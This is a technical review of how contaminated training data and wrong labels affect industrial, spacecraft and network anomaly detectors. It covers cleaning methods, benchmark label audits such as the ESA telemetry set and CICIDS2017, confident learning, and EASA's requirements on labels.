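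PatchCore's location score drops by 9.5 points at 4% contamination and by only 2.2 more up to 16%. Baitieva and colleagues don't explain this, but it fits the way a memory bank works, since one stored example of a defect is enough and further copies add little. Nearly all of the drop comes from the 12 components, where the score fell from 90.2% to 72.8% at 4%. On the pills it fell only from 92.7% to 91.0%, so the harm depends heavily on the product. (The remaining product has no marked defect locations.)

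PatchCore's AUROC falls much less, probably because an image's score depends on its most unusual patch. If a stored scratch resembles all of a new scratch except its end, the end still flags the image, but the anomaly map misses the rest of the scratch. Reverse distillation's location score barely changes, as the small share of defective locations would suggest, but its AUROC falls by 3.5 points. Part of this drop may come from training on fewer normal images, since defective ones replaced some of them.

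At 16% contamination, PatchCore still has the higher AUROC, but reverse distillation could pass more of the good parts. A factory that must not miss defects would prefer reverse distillation, although the gap is small and PatchCore's figures fluctuate.

InReaCh is the only detector whose AUROC rises under contamination. It also compares patches with stored ones, but stores a patch only if it finds close counterparts in many other images, so it leaves out a scratch that appears on a single product. This explains why contamination does it little harm, but not why its AUROC rises by 7 points at 4% contamination, which Baitieva and colleagues don't explain either. InReaCh was the weakest of the eight detectors on clean data, and at 16% contamination it is still 6 points behind PatchCore.

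Just as oddly, when false alarms are allowed on 2% of good parts, PatchCore catches 56.9% of defective parts after clean training but 87.1% after training with 4% contamination. A catch rate that high implies an AUROC of at least 85.4%, so the measured AUROC of 87.3% leaves almost no room for the detector to catch more defects at looser thresholds. Baitieva and colleagues call for further investigation. The result does not justify adding defects to the training data, since moving defective images out of the test set may have changed its difficulty, or the calculation may contain an error.

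These contamination levels are also high for a factory. If inspectors miss a quarter of defects, 4% contamination would require about 14% of products to be defective, and 16% would require more than 40%. These levels are more plausible for records like Bristow's.

### Guessing the anomalies during training

Latent outlier exposure, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a detector guess which of its training examples are anomalous and learn from the guesses. It needs two penalties for each example. One applies if the example is normal and is large when it looks unusual, and the other applies if it is anomalous and is large when it looks ordinary. Training repeats three steps:

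1. Compute both penalties for every example.
2. Label as anomalous the examples whose "normal" penalty exceeds their "anomalous" penalty by the most. The expected contamination rate decides how many.
3. Update the weights using the "anomalous" penalty for these examples and the "normal" penalty for the rest.

A milder version applies half of each penalty to the suspect images. In both versions, the hidden defects help training instead of harming it, because the detector learns from them what a defect looks like.

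Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, point out that the method needs the contamination rate to avoid degenerate guesses, such as declaring everything anomalous. A wrong rate also causes errors. If 50 of 1,000 images are defective and the engineer assumes 10%, the method labels at least 50 sound images as anomalies and trains the detector to reject them. If the engineer assumes 2%, at least 30 defects keep their "normal" label.

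### Models that have seen different images

Before the final training, Zhang and colleagues remove images suspected of showing defects. They reason that a model easily recognises defect-free products it has never seen, because these all look alike, but not new defects.

1. Split the training images at random into five subsets.
2. Train one detector on each subset.
3. Let all five detectors score every training image, and average the scores.
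4. Keep the 40% of images with the lowest averages and train the final detector on them.

An image without defects might score 0.2 with all five detectors. An image showing a defect might score 0.3 with the detector that trained on it and 0.6 with the other four, for an average of 0.54. The four higher scores raise its average enough to remove it from the training set.

They tested this on Real-IAD, a collection of images of 30 products, with test sets of 500 sound and 500 defective images each. SoftPatch, one of the methods they compared it with, is a variant of PatchCore that filters out suspicious patches before it builds the bank and reduces the influence of doubtful ones that remain. The AUROC was:

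| Defective training images | Zhang and colleagues' filter | SoftPatch | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| 40% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 88.1% |

The filter performs best up to 10%, falls behind SoftPatch at 20%, and does worse than unprotected PatchCore at 40%. Zhang and colleagues explain that each subset then contains so many defects that the detectors learn them.

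The comparison also can't show how much the filter contributes, because the final detector is a recent reconstruction model called Dinomaly and the results table has no figure for Dinomaly trained on the unfiltered images. The steriliser study had the same gap. The lead at 0%, where there is nothing to filter, suggests much of the advantage comes from the better detector.

Keeping 40% of the images is drastic when few are defective. With 1,000 images and 10% contamination, the filter discards at least 500 sound ones, starting with those that have unusual but harmless features. This did little harm on Real-IAD's uniform products, but it could do more harm with machines that have many operating states.

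### The first ten rounds of an autoencoder

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, look for contaminated examples by tracking how an autoencoder learns. They train it for only ten rounds, while its output is still changing a lot, and after each round measure how similar every example is to its reconstruction. They then compute how much the round-to-round changes in similarity vary.

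Suppose the similarity for one example goes 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85. The changes are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For another example it goes 0.50, 0.45, 0.65, 0.55, and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.13. Masakuna and colleagues then use an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, to find the examples with unusual values, and delete them. Any other detector can train on the remaining examples.

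The method does not need the contamination rate. In tests with eight detectors and ten datasets, mostly network traffic and images, it removed up to 100% of the contamination, kept at least 90% of the normal data, and improved the F1 score by 11.2% on average. Cleaning the data first even raised the F1 score of latent outlier exposure by 0.01 to 0.16.

These averages need some caution because the paper's figures conflict. One table shows the autoencoder's F1 on a set of product images rising from 0.76 to 0.77, while another gives the gain as 0.04. The second table also lists p-values of 1.13 and 1.19, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The researchers set the alarm thresholds using a fifth of the test data, including its labels, which an operator with no examples of known faults could not do.

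Masakuna and colleagues report that their method struggles when contamination exceeds about 23% and flags "anomalies" even in a clean dataset. Most of the normal examples it deletes lie in sparse regions or at the edges of the data. Deleting them may cause false alarms later. GE similarly deleted clusters that represented rare but healthy vibration.

### Relabelling sensor windows by their influence

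Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, work with sensor sequences, such as readings from servers and electrical recordings of the heart and brain. They assume that engineers have ten labelled examples of each known kind of anomaly, alongside a large set of windows assumed to be normal. After an initial round of training, they estimate how each window affects the detector's errors on a validation set:

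influence = −(gradient of the validation loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the window's own loss)

H describes the curvature of the training loss. If the influence is positive, giving the window more weight would increase the validation errors. The method then treats the window's label as wrong and changes it from "normal" to "anomalous".

Relabelling a mislabelled window should help about twice as much as deleting it. If d is a window's deviation from the usual scores and a is a fixed margin, the loss is d for a window labelled normal and a − d for one labelled anomalous. The gradients of these losses are equal in size and opposite in direction. Deleting the window therefore removes a harmful update, while relabelling it also adds a useful one of the same size.

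In practice, relabelling suspected anomalies helps only slightly more than dropping them. Zhou and colleagues contaminated the training data of eight datasets with 2% anomalies. The average AUROC was 68.0% when they kept the suspected anomalies as normal, 71.0% when they dropped them and 71.9% when they relabelled them. Relabelling randomly chosen windows in the same way gave 65.4%, worse than keeping the suspected anomalies as normal, so the choice of windows matters. When the ten labelled examples all came from one kind of anomaly, relabelling beat dropping by about 2 points, perhaps because the suspected anomalies included other kinds.

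The method's design has two weaknesses. Once training has converged, the influences of all the examples add up to zero, so some examples come out as harmful even if every label is right. The validation set is a random fifth of the training data, so it also contains hidden anomalies. At 2% they are outnumbered, but if a fault is common in the records, the method will score a mislabelled window of that fault as helpful. The datasets are also hard, and on one of them the full method reached an AUROC of only 59%, not far above chance.

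### Correcting the scores after training

An operator who buys a finished detector may have no access to its training data. For this case, Patra and Ben Taieb leave the detector alone and correct its output with outside evidence:

corrected normality = detector's normality score + T/β

T is the evidence that the product is normal, and β controls how much the evidence counts. Suppose a detector trained on scratched products gives a scratched part a normality score of −1.0 and a sound part −1.2, so the scratched part looks more normal. If the evidence is 0.2 for the scratched part and 0.9 for the sound one, and β is 0.5, the corrected scores are −0.6 and 0.6, and the sound part correctly scores higher.

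The formula comes from multiplying the detector's estimated probability of each image by exp(T/β) and rescaling. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that this brings the estimate closer to the true distribution of normal products exactly when the average of T/β over normal products exceeds the log of the rescaling factor. Roughly, the evidence has to favour normal products over whatever else the detector has learnt to accept.

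For images, their evidence comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It compares each image with descriptions of an intact and of a damaged product. With 10% contamination and β = 0.5, the AUROC was:

| Detector and images | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, MVTec (15 objects and textures) | 70.5% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| FastFlow, MVTec | 84.2% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
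| PatchCore, VisA (12 objects) | 27.2% | 74.5% | 62.9% |
| Reverse distillation, Real-IAD (30 products) | 89.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

The combination clearly beats both of its parts only for FastFlow, which models the probability of normal features and was about as good as CLIP. On MVTec, the combination raises PatchCore's score by 16 points, but CLIP alone would have done as well. On Real-IAD, adding weak evidence to a good detector lowers its score by 20 points.

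PatchCore's 27.2% is far below chance because, on these datasets, Patra and Ben Taieb copied defective test images into the training set and also left them in the test set. The memory bank then contains patches from the defective images being scored, so their distances are close to zero and they look more normal than any sound product. With this overlap, PatchCore scored 70.1% on Real-IAD at 10% contamination, compared with 90.4% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the test set was apparently separate. The lower figure is relevant to someone searching old records for hidden defects, and the higher one to someone inspecting new products.

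Patra and Ben Taieb also propose to set β automatically, by giving more weight to whichever source is more confident. As published, the formula can hardly do this, because it calculates confidence from the rank of each image among the test images. Any two sets of scores without ties produce the same set of ranks, so β comes out close to 1 however informative the evidence is. This halves the weight of the evidence compared with β = 0.5, which explains why the automatic setting limits the damage in some cases and reduces the gain in others.

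For machines, the evidence could be a physical rule. Bristow's old vibration limit caught the damaged hinge bearings that the learned model missed, and adding such a limit to the score would be a simple way to use this method. The evidence must not come from the same contaminated records, or it will share their errors.

### Common faults and faults that look normal

All of these remedies except outside evidence depend on hidden faults being rare and looking different from normal data. Zhang and colleagues' filter and the early autoencoder both perform worse at around 20% contamination, where faults are no longer rare.

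A fault that repeats can also look normal at a much lower rate of contamination. Suppose a worn tool leaves the same scratch on some products. If one scratched product is in the training set, four of the five detectors in the subset method never see the scratch. If there are 5, each detector has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing none of them. With 20, that chance falls to about 1%, so all five detectors have probably learnt the scratch and no longer disagree about it. In a set of 1,000 images, 20 scratched products would be only 2% contamination, and 20 different defects would be much easier to find. InReaCh has the same weakness, because it would find matching scratches in other images and store them.

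The defects that reach a factory's training set also look different from those in the experiments. Researchers contaminate their data with random defects that have already been recognised, whereas a factory's training set contains the ones that inspectors overlooked. These are probably fainter on average, and a filter that removes the most unusual images would leave many of them in. They do less harm to the detection of obvious defects, but they make the detector miss the faint ones, which a factory would most like help finding.

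Baitieva and colleagues distinguish structural defects, such as cracks, from logical ones, such as a missing component. If a screw is missing, each patch of the image may look like normal metal, and only the arrangement is wrong. On a dataset with many logical defects, PatchCore trained on clean images had an AUROC of 84.2% and could pass only 23.7% of the good parts. A method that cannot detect these defects in new products will not find them in its training data either.

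### Estimating the contamination rate

Only latent outlier exposure requires the user to enter the contamination rate, but the other methods need something in its place. For example, *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (Das and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to training images with a high loss, much as sample selection discards them in supervised training, and uses a few labelled defects as a guide. The user doesn't enter a rate but does limit how unequal the weights may become, and the right limit depends on how many images are defective.

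| Method | Contamination rate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Latent outlier exposure | Required | A second penalty for anomalies |
| Filtering with five detectors | Not required | A fixed share of images to keep |
| Early autoencoder training | Not required | A cut-off for unusual learning behaviour |
| Lower weights for high losses | Not required | A limit on the weights and a few labelled defects |
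| Relabelling by influence | Not required | Ten labelled anomalies of each known kind |
| Score correction | Not required | Independent evidence and its weight |

Estimating the rate from unlabelled data requires further assumptions. Patra and Ben Taieb describe two methods by Perini and colleagues. The 2022 method transfers the rate from a similar dataset where it is known. This works for a second production line making the same part but less well for a new product. The 2023 method fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores of anomaly detectors and estimates how much of the mixture is anomalous.

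Scores alone are not enough to estimate how many images show defects. If 3% of the images form a separate group with high scores, they could show defects or sound products from a different supplier whose metal is another colour. Defects that score like normal products would not form a separate group, so counting the group would give too low an estimate.

Checking a random sample of the training images is often simpler. If a second inspector finds no defects in 300 of them, and would have noticed any that were there, the contamination is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the inspector misses a quarter of defects, that bound rises to about 1.3%. The second inspector may miss far more than a quarter, because the first has already removed the obvious defects. An X-ray or pressure test of the actual parts would give a more reliable estimate, since it doesn't depend on eyesight.

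## Wrong labels in the test data of spacecraft and network monitors

Baitieva and colleagues hid known defects among their training images, but they scored every detector on test images whose labels they trusted. Few operators have such a test set, because their test labels usually come from the same records as the training labels and contain the same mistakes. These mistakes make a detector worse in training and also make its test score misleading, so a good detector can look poor and a poor one good.

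### A flawless detector with a low score

The 10,000 windows from the first section can also serve as test data. Of these, 80 of the 100 faulty windows and 99 of the 9,900 healthy ones are labelled "faulty". A flawless detector flags exactly the 100 real faults. It finds 80 of the 179 windows labelled "faulty", so its measured recall (the share of labelled faults that it finds) is 45%. The other 20 real faults are labelled "healthy" and count as false alarms, so its measured precision (the share of its alarms that are labelled faults) is 80%.

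Suppose a second detector was trained on records with the same mistakes. It finds 70 of the 80 recorded faults and none of the 20 unrecorded ones. It also flags 60 of the 99 healthy windows labelled "faulty", because it has learnt to associate the sensor artefacts in them with that label.

| Detector | Measured precision | Measured recall | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 80% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
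| Copies the labelling mistakes | 100% | 73% | 54% | 70% |

The second detector has the higher F1 score, 0.84 to 0.57, although nearly half of its alarms are false and it misses 30 of the 100 faults.

AUROC doesn't prevent this. The flawless detector scores 72% and the copying one about 86%, if the windows that neither flags are in random order. Menon and colleagues proved that the better detector keeps the higher AUROC when label errors depend only on the true class, but here the labelling rule gets a particular kind of window wrong, and the copying detector gets the same kind wrong.

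### Mislabelled stretches in public benchmarks

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the public datasets that most papers on anomaly detection in sensor data used, which came from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and a university laboratory. Wu and Keogh found wrong labels in all of them, both unlabelled anomalies and normal data labelled as anomalous.

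One example comes from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. In a series called G-1, the only labelled anomaly is a stretch where a reading that normally moves up and down freezes. The reading freezes in much the same way on two other occasions, which have no label. A detector that finds all three stretches therefore has a measured precision of 33%, while one that finds only the labelled stretch has 100%.

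The Yahoo data contain similar cases. In one series, only one of two almost identical sudden dropouts is labelled. In another, the label covers only part of a flat line. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh counted at least seven more events that stand out as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest march, so a detector that found only those seven would score zero.

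They made these judgements mostly by eye, and they acknowledge that the datasets' creators may have had other information. Two identical traces can have different causes, since a reading may freeze because of a fault or because someone switched a device off. If the creators knew the cause, the labels would be right, but a detector given only the trace could not reproduce them, so the test would still be unfair.

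Wu and Keogh found three other flaws:

- **Trivial problems.** A single line of code could find the anomalies in 316 of the 367 Yahoo series. They searched for the best settings separately for each series with the labels in hand, so this 86% is not a fair comparison with a detector that has to work on new data. It does show that most of the anomalies are easy to separate.
- **Too many anomalies.** In three of the NASA series, a single labelled stretch covers more than half of the test data.
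- **Anomalies near the end.** Recordings often stop when the equipment fails, so a program that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

Long stretches labelled anomalous are especially harmful under a popular scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it. Suppose a stretch has 500 points and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. The chance that it misses the whole stretch is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so it almost always gets credit for all 500 points.

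They advised abandoning these datasets and built a replacement archive in which every test series has exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to point to its most likely location. For some series, they confirmed the anomaly with a second instrument. In one, a patient's pulse signal has a subtle irregularity, and an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat at that point. This comes close to a verified label. But because every series is known to contain one anomaly, the detector never has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the archive does not measure false alarms.

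Newer datasets also have labelling problems. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) reports single normal time steps between anomalous ones, which look like labelling errors. Because of such problems, *PaAno* (2026) tests on TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark that corrects inconsistent labels, and does not use point adjustment.

### How the European Space Agency labelled its telemetry

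The European Space Agency (ESA) published a benchmark that addresses these four flaws. *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, by Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, describes 2.3 billion readings from three spacecraft. Spacecraft operations engineers chose the missions because they contained anomalies that were hard to catch with simple limits on each reading.

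The labelling began with the agency's anomaly reports, which have the same weaknesses as a repair log. They give approximate times, name only a few of the affected channels (a channel is one stream of readings, such as a voltage), and often leave out well-known anomalies. Machine-learning engineers therefore went through the whole signal again and ran several detection algorithms over it to find unmarked events.

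The algorithms found many unusual stretches, but most were not faults. As Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection*, they were mainly planned manoeuvres and other operations, which nobody would report as anomalies. The team responded by sorting events into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Events | Should operators get an alarm? |
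|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Unplanned and unwanted change, such as a hardware failure | 157 | Always |
| Rare nominal event | Unusual but planned or expected change, such as a manoeuvre | 716 | At most the first time |
| Communication gap | Unusually long stretch of missing data | 401 | Normally not |
| Invalid segment | Values that break the mission's validity rules | 156 | Normally not |

Telling an anomaly from a planned event often requires information outside the trace. In one mission, similar changes in the same channels are sometimes anomalies and sometimes planned events, depending on whether the ground had sent a command. A reset, for example, is normal if operators ordered it and a fault otherwise. This supports the suspicion that identical stretches in the older NASA data could deserve different labels, but the ESA dataset includes the commands, so a detector can learn the difference.

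The team labelled each channel separately and focused on the exact start of each anomaly, because the end is often a matter of opinion. The main score therefore requires only that an alarm overlap the labelled stretch.

When detection algorithms are used to find missing labels, an event that neither they nor the operators noticed keeps the label "normal", and a better detector that finds it is scored as raising a false alarm. The final labels may therefore slightly favour detectors that resemble the ones used in the search. The team sometimes overruled the algorithms. On three days, many algorithms flagged small gaps left by a rapidly changing sampling rate, but the engineers kept the label "normal" because such changes are expected. Kotowski and colleagues accept that some wrong labels remain and invite corrections.

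### How detectors scored on the ESA data

Kotowski and colleagues tested detectors on two of the three missions. They dropped the third because its few anomalies were trivial by Wu and Keogh's definition and its data had many gaps. For each mission they kept, they trained detectors on the first half of the data and tested them on the second.

The main score counts events instead of single readings. A simple count has a loophole, since a detector that raises one endless alarm overlaps every event and has no separate false alarms. The benchmark closes it with a correction:

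precision = (correct alarms / all alarms) × (1 − share of normal time spent in alarm)

For the endless alarm, the second factor is 0. The precision then goes into an F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall, because the operators' main complaint about existing systems was false alarms:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Each mission has a small test on a few important channels and a full test on all the monitored ones:

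| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, all 58 | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, all 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Telemanom, adapted, weak alarms removed | 0.786 | 0.061 | 0.842 | 0.071 |
| The same, all alarms kept | 0.178 | 0.008 | 0.224 | 0.064 |
| Isolation forest on time windows | below 0.001 | out of memory | 0.949 | 0.042 |
| Principal components | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.079 |
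| Limit at 5 standard deviations | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.064 |

Telemanom forecasts each channel with a recurrent network and flags large forecast errors. On the full set for Mission 1, the best version found 87% of the events, but its precision was only 5%, meaning roughly one alarm in 20 was correct. More channels give a detector more chances to be wrong, and a false alarm in one channel often spreads to linked channels. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that none of these detectors is ready for use.

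The one excellent score, 0.949, counts both anomalies and planned events as correct detections, because none of the detectors can tell them apart. Mission 2 has 613 planned events and 31 anomalies, so the isolation forest scored well mainly by finding manoeuvres, and operators don't want repeated alerts about those. No detector identified all nine anomalies in the test data. With so few anomalies, changing the label of a single one would move recall by 11 points, so small differences between detectors on this test mean little.

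The ranking also changed between two versions of the paper. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024), the limit at 5 standard deviations scored best on the full set for Mission 2, with 0.241. In the later journal version, it scores 0.064 and principal components score best. Relabelling probably did not cause the change, because the event counts and Telemanom's scores are the same in both versions. The researchers more probably changed how they ran the simple detectors, which affects the ranking as much as the choice of method does.

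Later results look much better but are hard to compare with earlier ones. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the labelled anomalies. Their best network, which learns which channels influence each other, reached an F0.5 of 0.78 on all channels of Mission 1, where Telemanom had 0.061. Their score omits the correction for long alarms, and some of their figures conflict. The network's precision of 83% and recall of 63% would give an accuracy of 56% under their definition for events, but they report 98%. They may have counted single time steps instead of events, which would make the test easier. Another of their networks has five results that are identical on two missions, probably because of a copying error.

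ESA also ran a public competition with a separate test set. The entry described in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) came first on the public leaderboard with 0.931 and third on the private one with 0.853. Entrants can tune their methods to the scores on a public leaderboard, so some of the drop probably comes from fitting to that leaderboard's events, including any that are mislabelled. The method learnt typical shapes from known anomalies, which suggests that good labels on past events help a lot with this kind of data.

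### Network attacks that the labels got wrong

The CICIDS2017 dataset plays a similar role in network security. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded traffic from 3 to 7 July 2017 while staging attacks such as password guessing, port scans and floods of requests. A program called CICFlowMeter divided the traffic into flows, each containing the packets of one exchange between two machines, and described each flow with about 80 numbers. The dataset contains over 2.8 million labelled flows.

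Users reported many errors in the data, even though the researchers staged the attacks, which should make the labels as reliable as those from a seeded fault test. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists wrongly built flows, duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and labelling mistakes, and *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) links several of these faults to CICFlowMeter.

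Two of the errors show how a staged attack can still produce wrong labels:

- **Broken flows.** The program treated the first packet that announced the end of a connection as its last. The remaining packets became a tiny flow of their own, which contained nothing harmful but could still get the label "attack".
- **Failed attacks.** The labels depended on the machines involved and the time of the attack. If an attacking machine opened a connection but never sent anything harmful through it, the flow still counted as an attack. The equivalent in a seeded fault test would be a bearing labelled "damaged" although the drill had slipped.

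Engelen and colleagues repaired the labels using the recorded packets, which the institute had published along with the flows. They corrected the program, rebuilt the flows and relabelled them, with a separate label for failed attacks. They could do this only because the raw recording still existed. A company that keeps only the computed features of its vibration signals could not.

According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a later study by Lanvin and colleagues showed that such errors substantially change detectors' measured performance. But *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) found that a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, scored consistently high on both the original data and the corrected versions.

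Both results can be right. Each time, the random forest's training and test labels came from the same rule, so it could reproduce the rule whether or not the rule was correct. High scores on the original data are therefore no evidence that its labels were good, just as the copying detector's 100% precision was no evidence of good labels in the example.

The 2026 study started from the corrected data and also removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left 1,715,197 flows. Much of the reduction from 2.8 million may come from the duplicates. If they stay in, a detector can score well by memorising flows that appear in both the training and test sets. Removing identical flows with conflicting labels is more debatable. No detector could get both copies right, but the ambiguity may be real, in which case a test without such flows is easier than monitoring the actual network.

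Only 104 web attacks remain in the cleaned data, 32 of them in the test set, so one wrong label changes the recall for that type by about 3 points. The researchers left out two types because they had only 36 and 11 flows. Benign flows make up 84% of the data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 84% accurate. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) puts the accuracy of traditional methods on CICIDS2017 at 85 to 92%, only 1 to 8 points higher.

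That paper describes the dataset as a leading standard and uses the 2.8 million flows, years after the corrected data came out. Even papers that use the same release often report different contents. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in several papers and found no two alike, because researchers merge, thin out or drop attack types in different ways. Researchers therefore have no agreed ranking of detectors on the original labels from which to measure the effect of the corrections.

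Other monitoring datasets have been corrected with less publicity. In the record for its *Wind Turbine SCADA Data For Early Fault Detection* (2024), Fraunhofer IEE directs users of version 2 to version 5, which has some different labels, and warns that the timestamps in version 2 don't match the list of events. A score on this dataset is hard to interpret without the version number. The same will apply to the ESA data, whose creators plan further corrections.

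### Confident learning

Engelen and colleagues inspected the traffic closely to find errors, which takes time and expertise. Confident learning, a method described in *Confident Learning* (2019), produces a list of suspicious labels automatically from a classifier's predictions. It works in four steps:

1. **Predict every example with a model that has not seen it.** Divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every example has a probability for each class. A model that had trained on an example could have memorised its label.
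2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "faulty" is the average probability of a fault among the examples labelled "faulty". The threshold for "healthy" works the same way.
3. **Count the likely confusions.** An example whose probability for a class reaches that class's threshold probably belongs to it. If it reaches several, the highest probability decides. The counts go into a table of recorded class against likely class.
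4. **List the suspects.** These are the examples whose likely class differs from the recorded one. The table also yields estimates of the noise rates.

Six windows are enough to do this by hand:

| Window | Label | Probability healthy | Probability faulty | Likely class | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 0.98 | 0.02 | Healthy | No |
| 2 | Healthy | 0.90 | 0.10 | Healthy | No |
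| 3 | Healthy | 0.52 | 0.48 | Faulty | Yes |
| 4 | Faulty | 0.30 | 0.70 | Faulty | No |
| 5 | Faulty | 0.55 | 0.45 | Faulty | No |
| 6 | Faulty | 0.95 | 0.05 | Healthy | Yes |

The threshold for "healthy" is the average of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.52, or 0.80. The threshold for "faulty" is the average of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.40. Window 3 is below the threshold for "healthy", but its 0.48 for "faulty" is above 0.40, so it is probably an unrecorded fault. Window 6 is probably a healthy window with a "faulty" label.

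The separate thresholds matter for windows 3 and 5. A rule that picks the more probable class would keep window 3 and flag window 5. But this model generally gives low fault probabilities, averaging only 0.40 even for windows labelled "faulty", so 0.45 is fairly strong evidence of a fault. Detectors trained on rare faults often give such low probabilities.

Each row has counts of two and one, so the method estimates that a third of the faulty windows are labelled "healthy" and a third of the healthy windows are labelled "faulty". Six windows are far too few for such an estimate. In a larger dataset, the method leaves out the examples that reach neither threshold and rescales the table to match the total number of labels in each class.

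Researchers used this method to audit ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio, and people then checked the examples it flagged. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change the ranking of models on these benchmarks. On a large image collection, however, a smaller network would have outperformed a larger one if the share of mislabelled examples had been 6 percentage points higher.

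A low rate of wrong labels is only modest reassurance for monitoring. Only 1.2% of the labels in the test set of 10,000 windows are wrong, yet the test set ranks the worse detector first, because the errors fall on a class with very few members and that detector makes the same errors.

### Labels that the model agrees with

Confident learning finds a wrong label only when the model's prediction differs from it. Because the model has learnt from the same labels, mistakes that follow a pattern tend to go undetected.

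The early bearing cracks from the first section show how the method fails. Late logging leaves only 14% of those windows labelled "faulty", so a well-fitted model gives them a 14% chance of a fault, although the true chance is 70%. If the thresholds are 0.60 for "faulty" and 0.98 for "healthy", the windows score 0.14 and 0.86, reach neither threshold, and don't appear on the list. The audit would probably find the clerk's random errors but miss the late logging, which does more harm.

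Dividing the data by window would make this worse. If one mixed-up record mislabels all 100 windows of a bearing, a model that trains on 80 of them and predicts the other 20 will match the wrong labels. All the windows from one machine, or from one log entry, therefore have to go in the same part.

Even on ordinary photographs, the examples flagged as mislabelled may differ from the errors that people see. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the two did not match well on a collection of small images. In monitoring, the flagged examples would probably include the faintest real faults, as they do in sample selection.

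A team should not simply delete windows with suspect labels from a test set, because this can inflate a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose a detector disagrees with 100 of 1,000 test labels, and 30 of those 100 labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 90%. If the team deletes all 100 windows, the accuracy rises to 100%, because the only windows left are those where the detector agrees with the label. If an expert examines the 100 windows and corrects the 30 wrong labels, the accuracy rises to 93%.

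Even 93% may be too high, since the expert has looked only at labels the model disagreed with. The copying detector in the first example flagged 60 healthy windows labelled "faulty", so an audit of its disagreements with the labels would have missed them all. The expert should also examine a random sample of the labels the model agrees with, using evidence the model never saw, such as the command log in the ESA data or the electrocardiogram in Wu and Keogh's archive.

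## Aviation requirements for checking labels

Checking a random sample of labels against independent evidence is slow and expensive, and an operator has little reason to do it unless a customer or regulator asks. Europe's aviation regulator has begun to ask for such checks.

Aviation's established standards don't cover mislabelled data. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, assumes that engineers write down what a program should do and then check the code against it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this and similar standards insufficient for AI systems, because engineers develop these systems from data instead of requirements. Checks on the code would not catch a wrong label in the training data.

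### What EASA asks of labels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (2024), which is guidance for companies that want approval for a machine-learning system. Its main objectives on labels are:

- **DA-04:** Define quality requirements for all training, test and verification data. They must cover the annotation process, the accuracy of the data, the ability to trace each item to its origin, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.
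- **DM-02:** Ensure that the labels meet those requirements. For a model trained on labels, this applies to the whole dataset. For unsupervised learning, which includes most anomaly detectors, it applies only to the test set.
- **DM-07:** Verify the data throughout the process.

In its notes on DM-07, EASA lists annotation errors among the mistakes to look for, especially when a team labels data by hand, and adds that "special attention should be paid to the verification of the data labelling". The company writes its own labelling rules and may have people, a program or a contractor apply them.

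These objectives set no maximum error rate and prescribe no way of checking labels. A company could allow 5% wrong labels and check them by having a second person read the same maintenance log, which would not catch wrong dates in the log. EASA took its list of data qualities from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. An engineer can check a runway's coordinates against a survey, but has no comparable reference for the condition of a gearbox that nobody has opened.

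Some other requirements would prevent mistakes seen in earlier cases. Companies must trace every item to its source and be able to repeat each processing step. Engelen and colleagues could repair the network-traffic labels only because the raw packets still existed. EASA also counts the removal of presumed outliers as a possible source of error, a risk with any filter that discards rare faults along with wrong labels.

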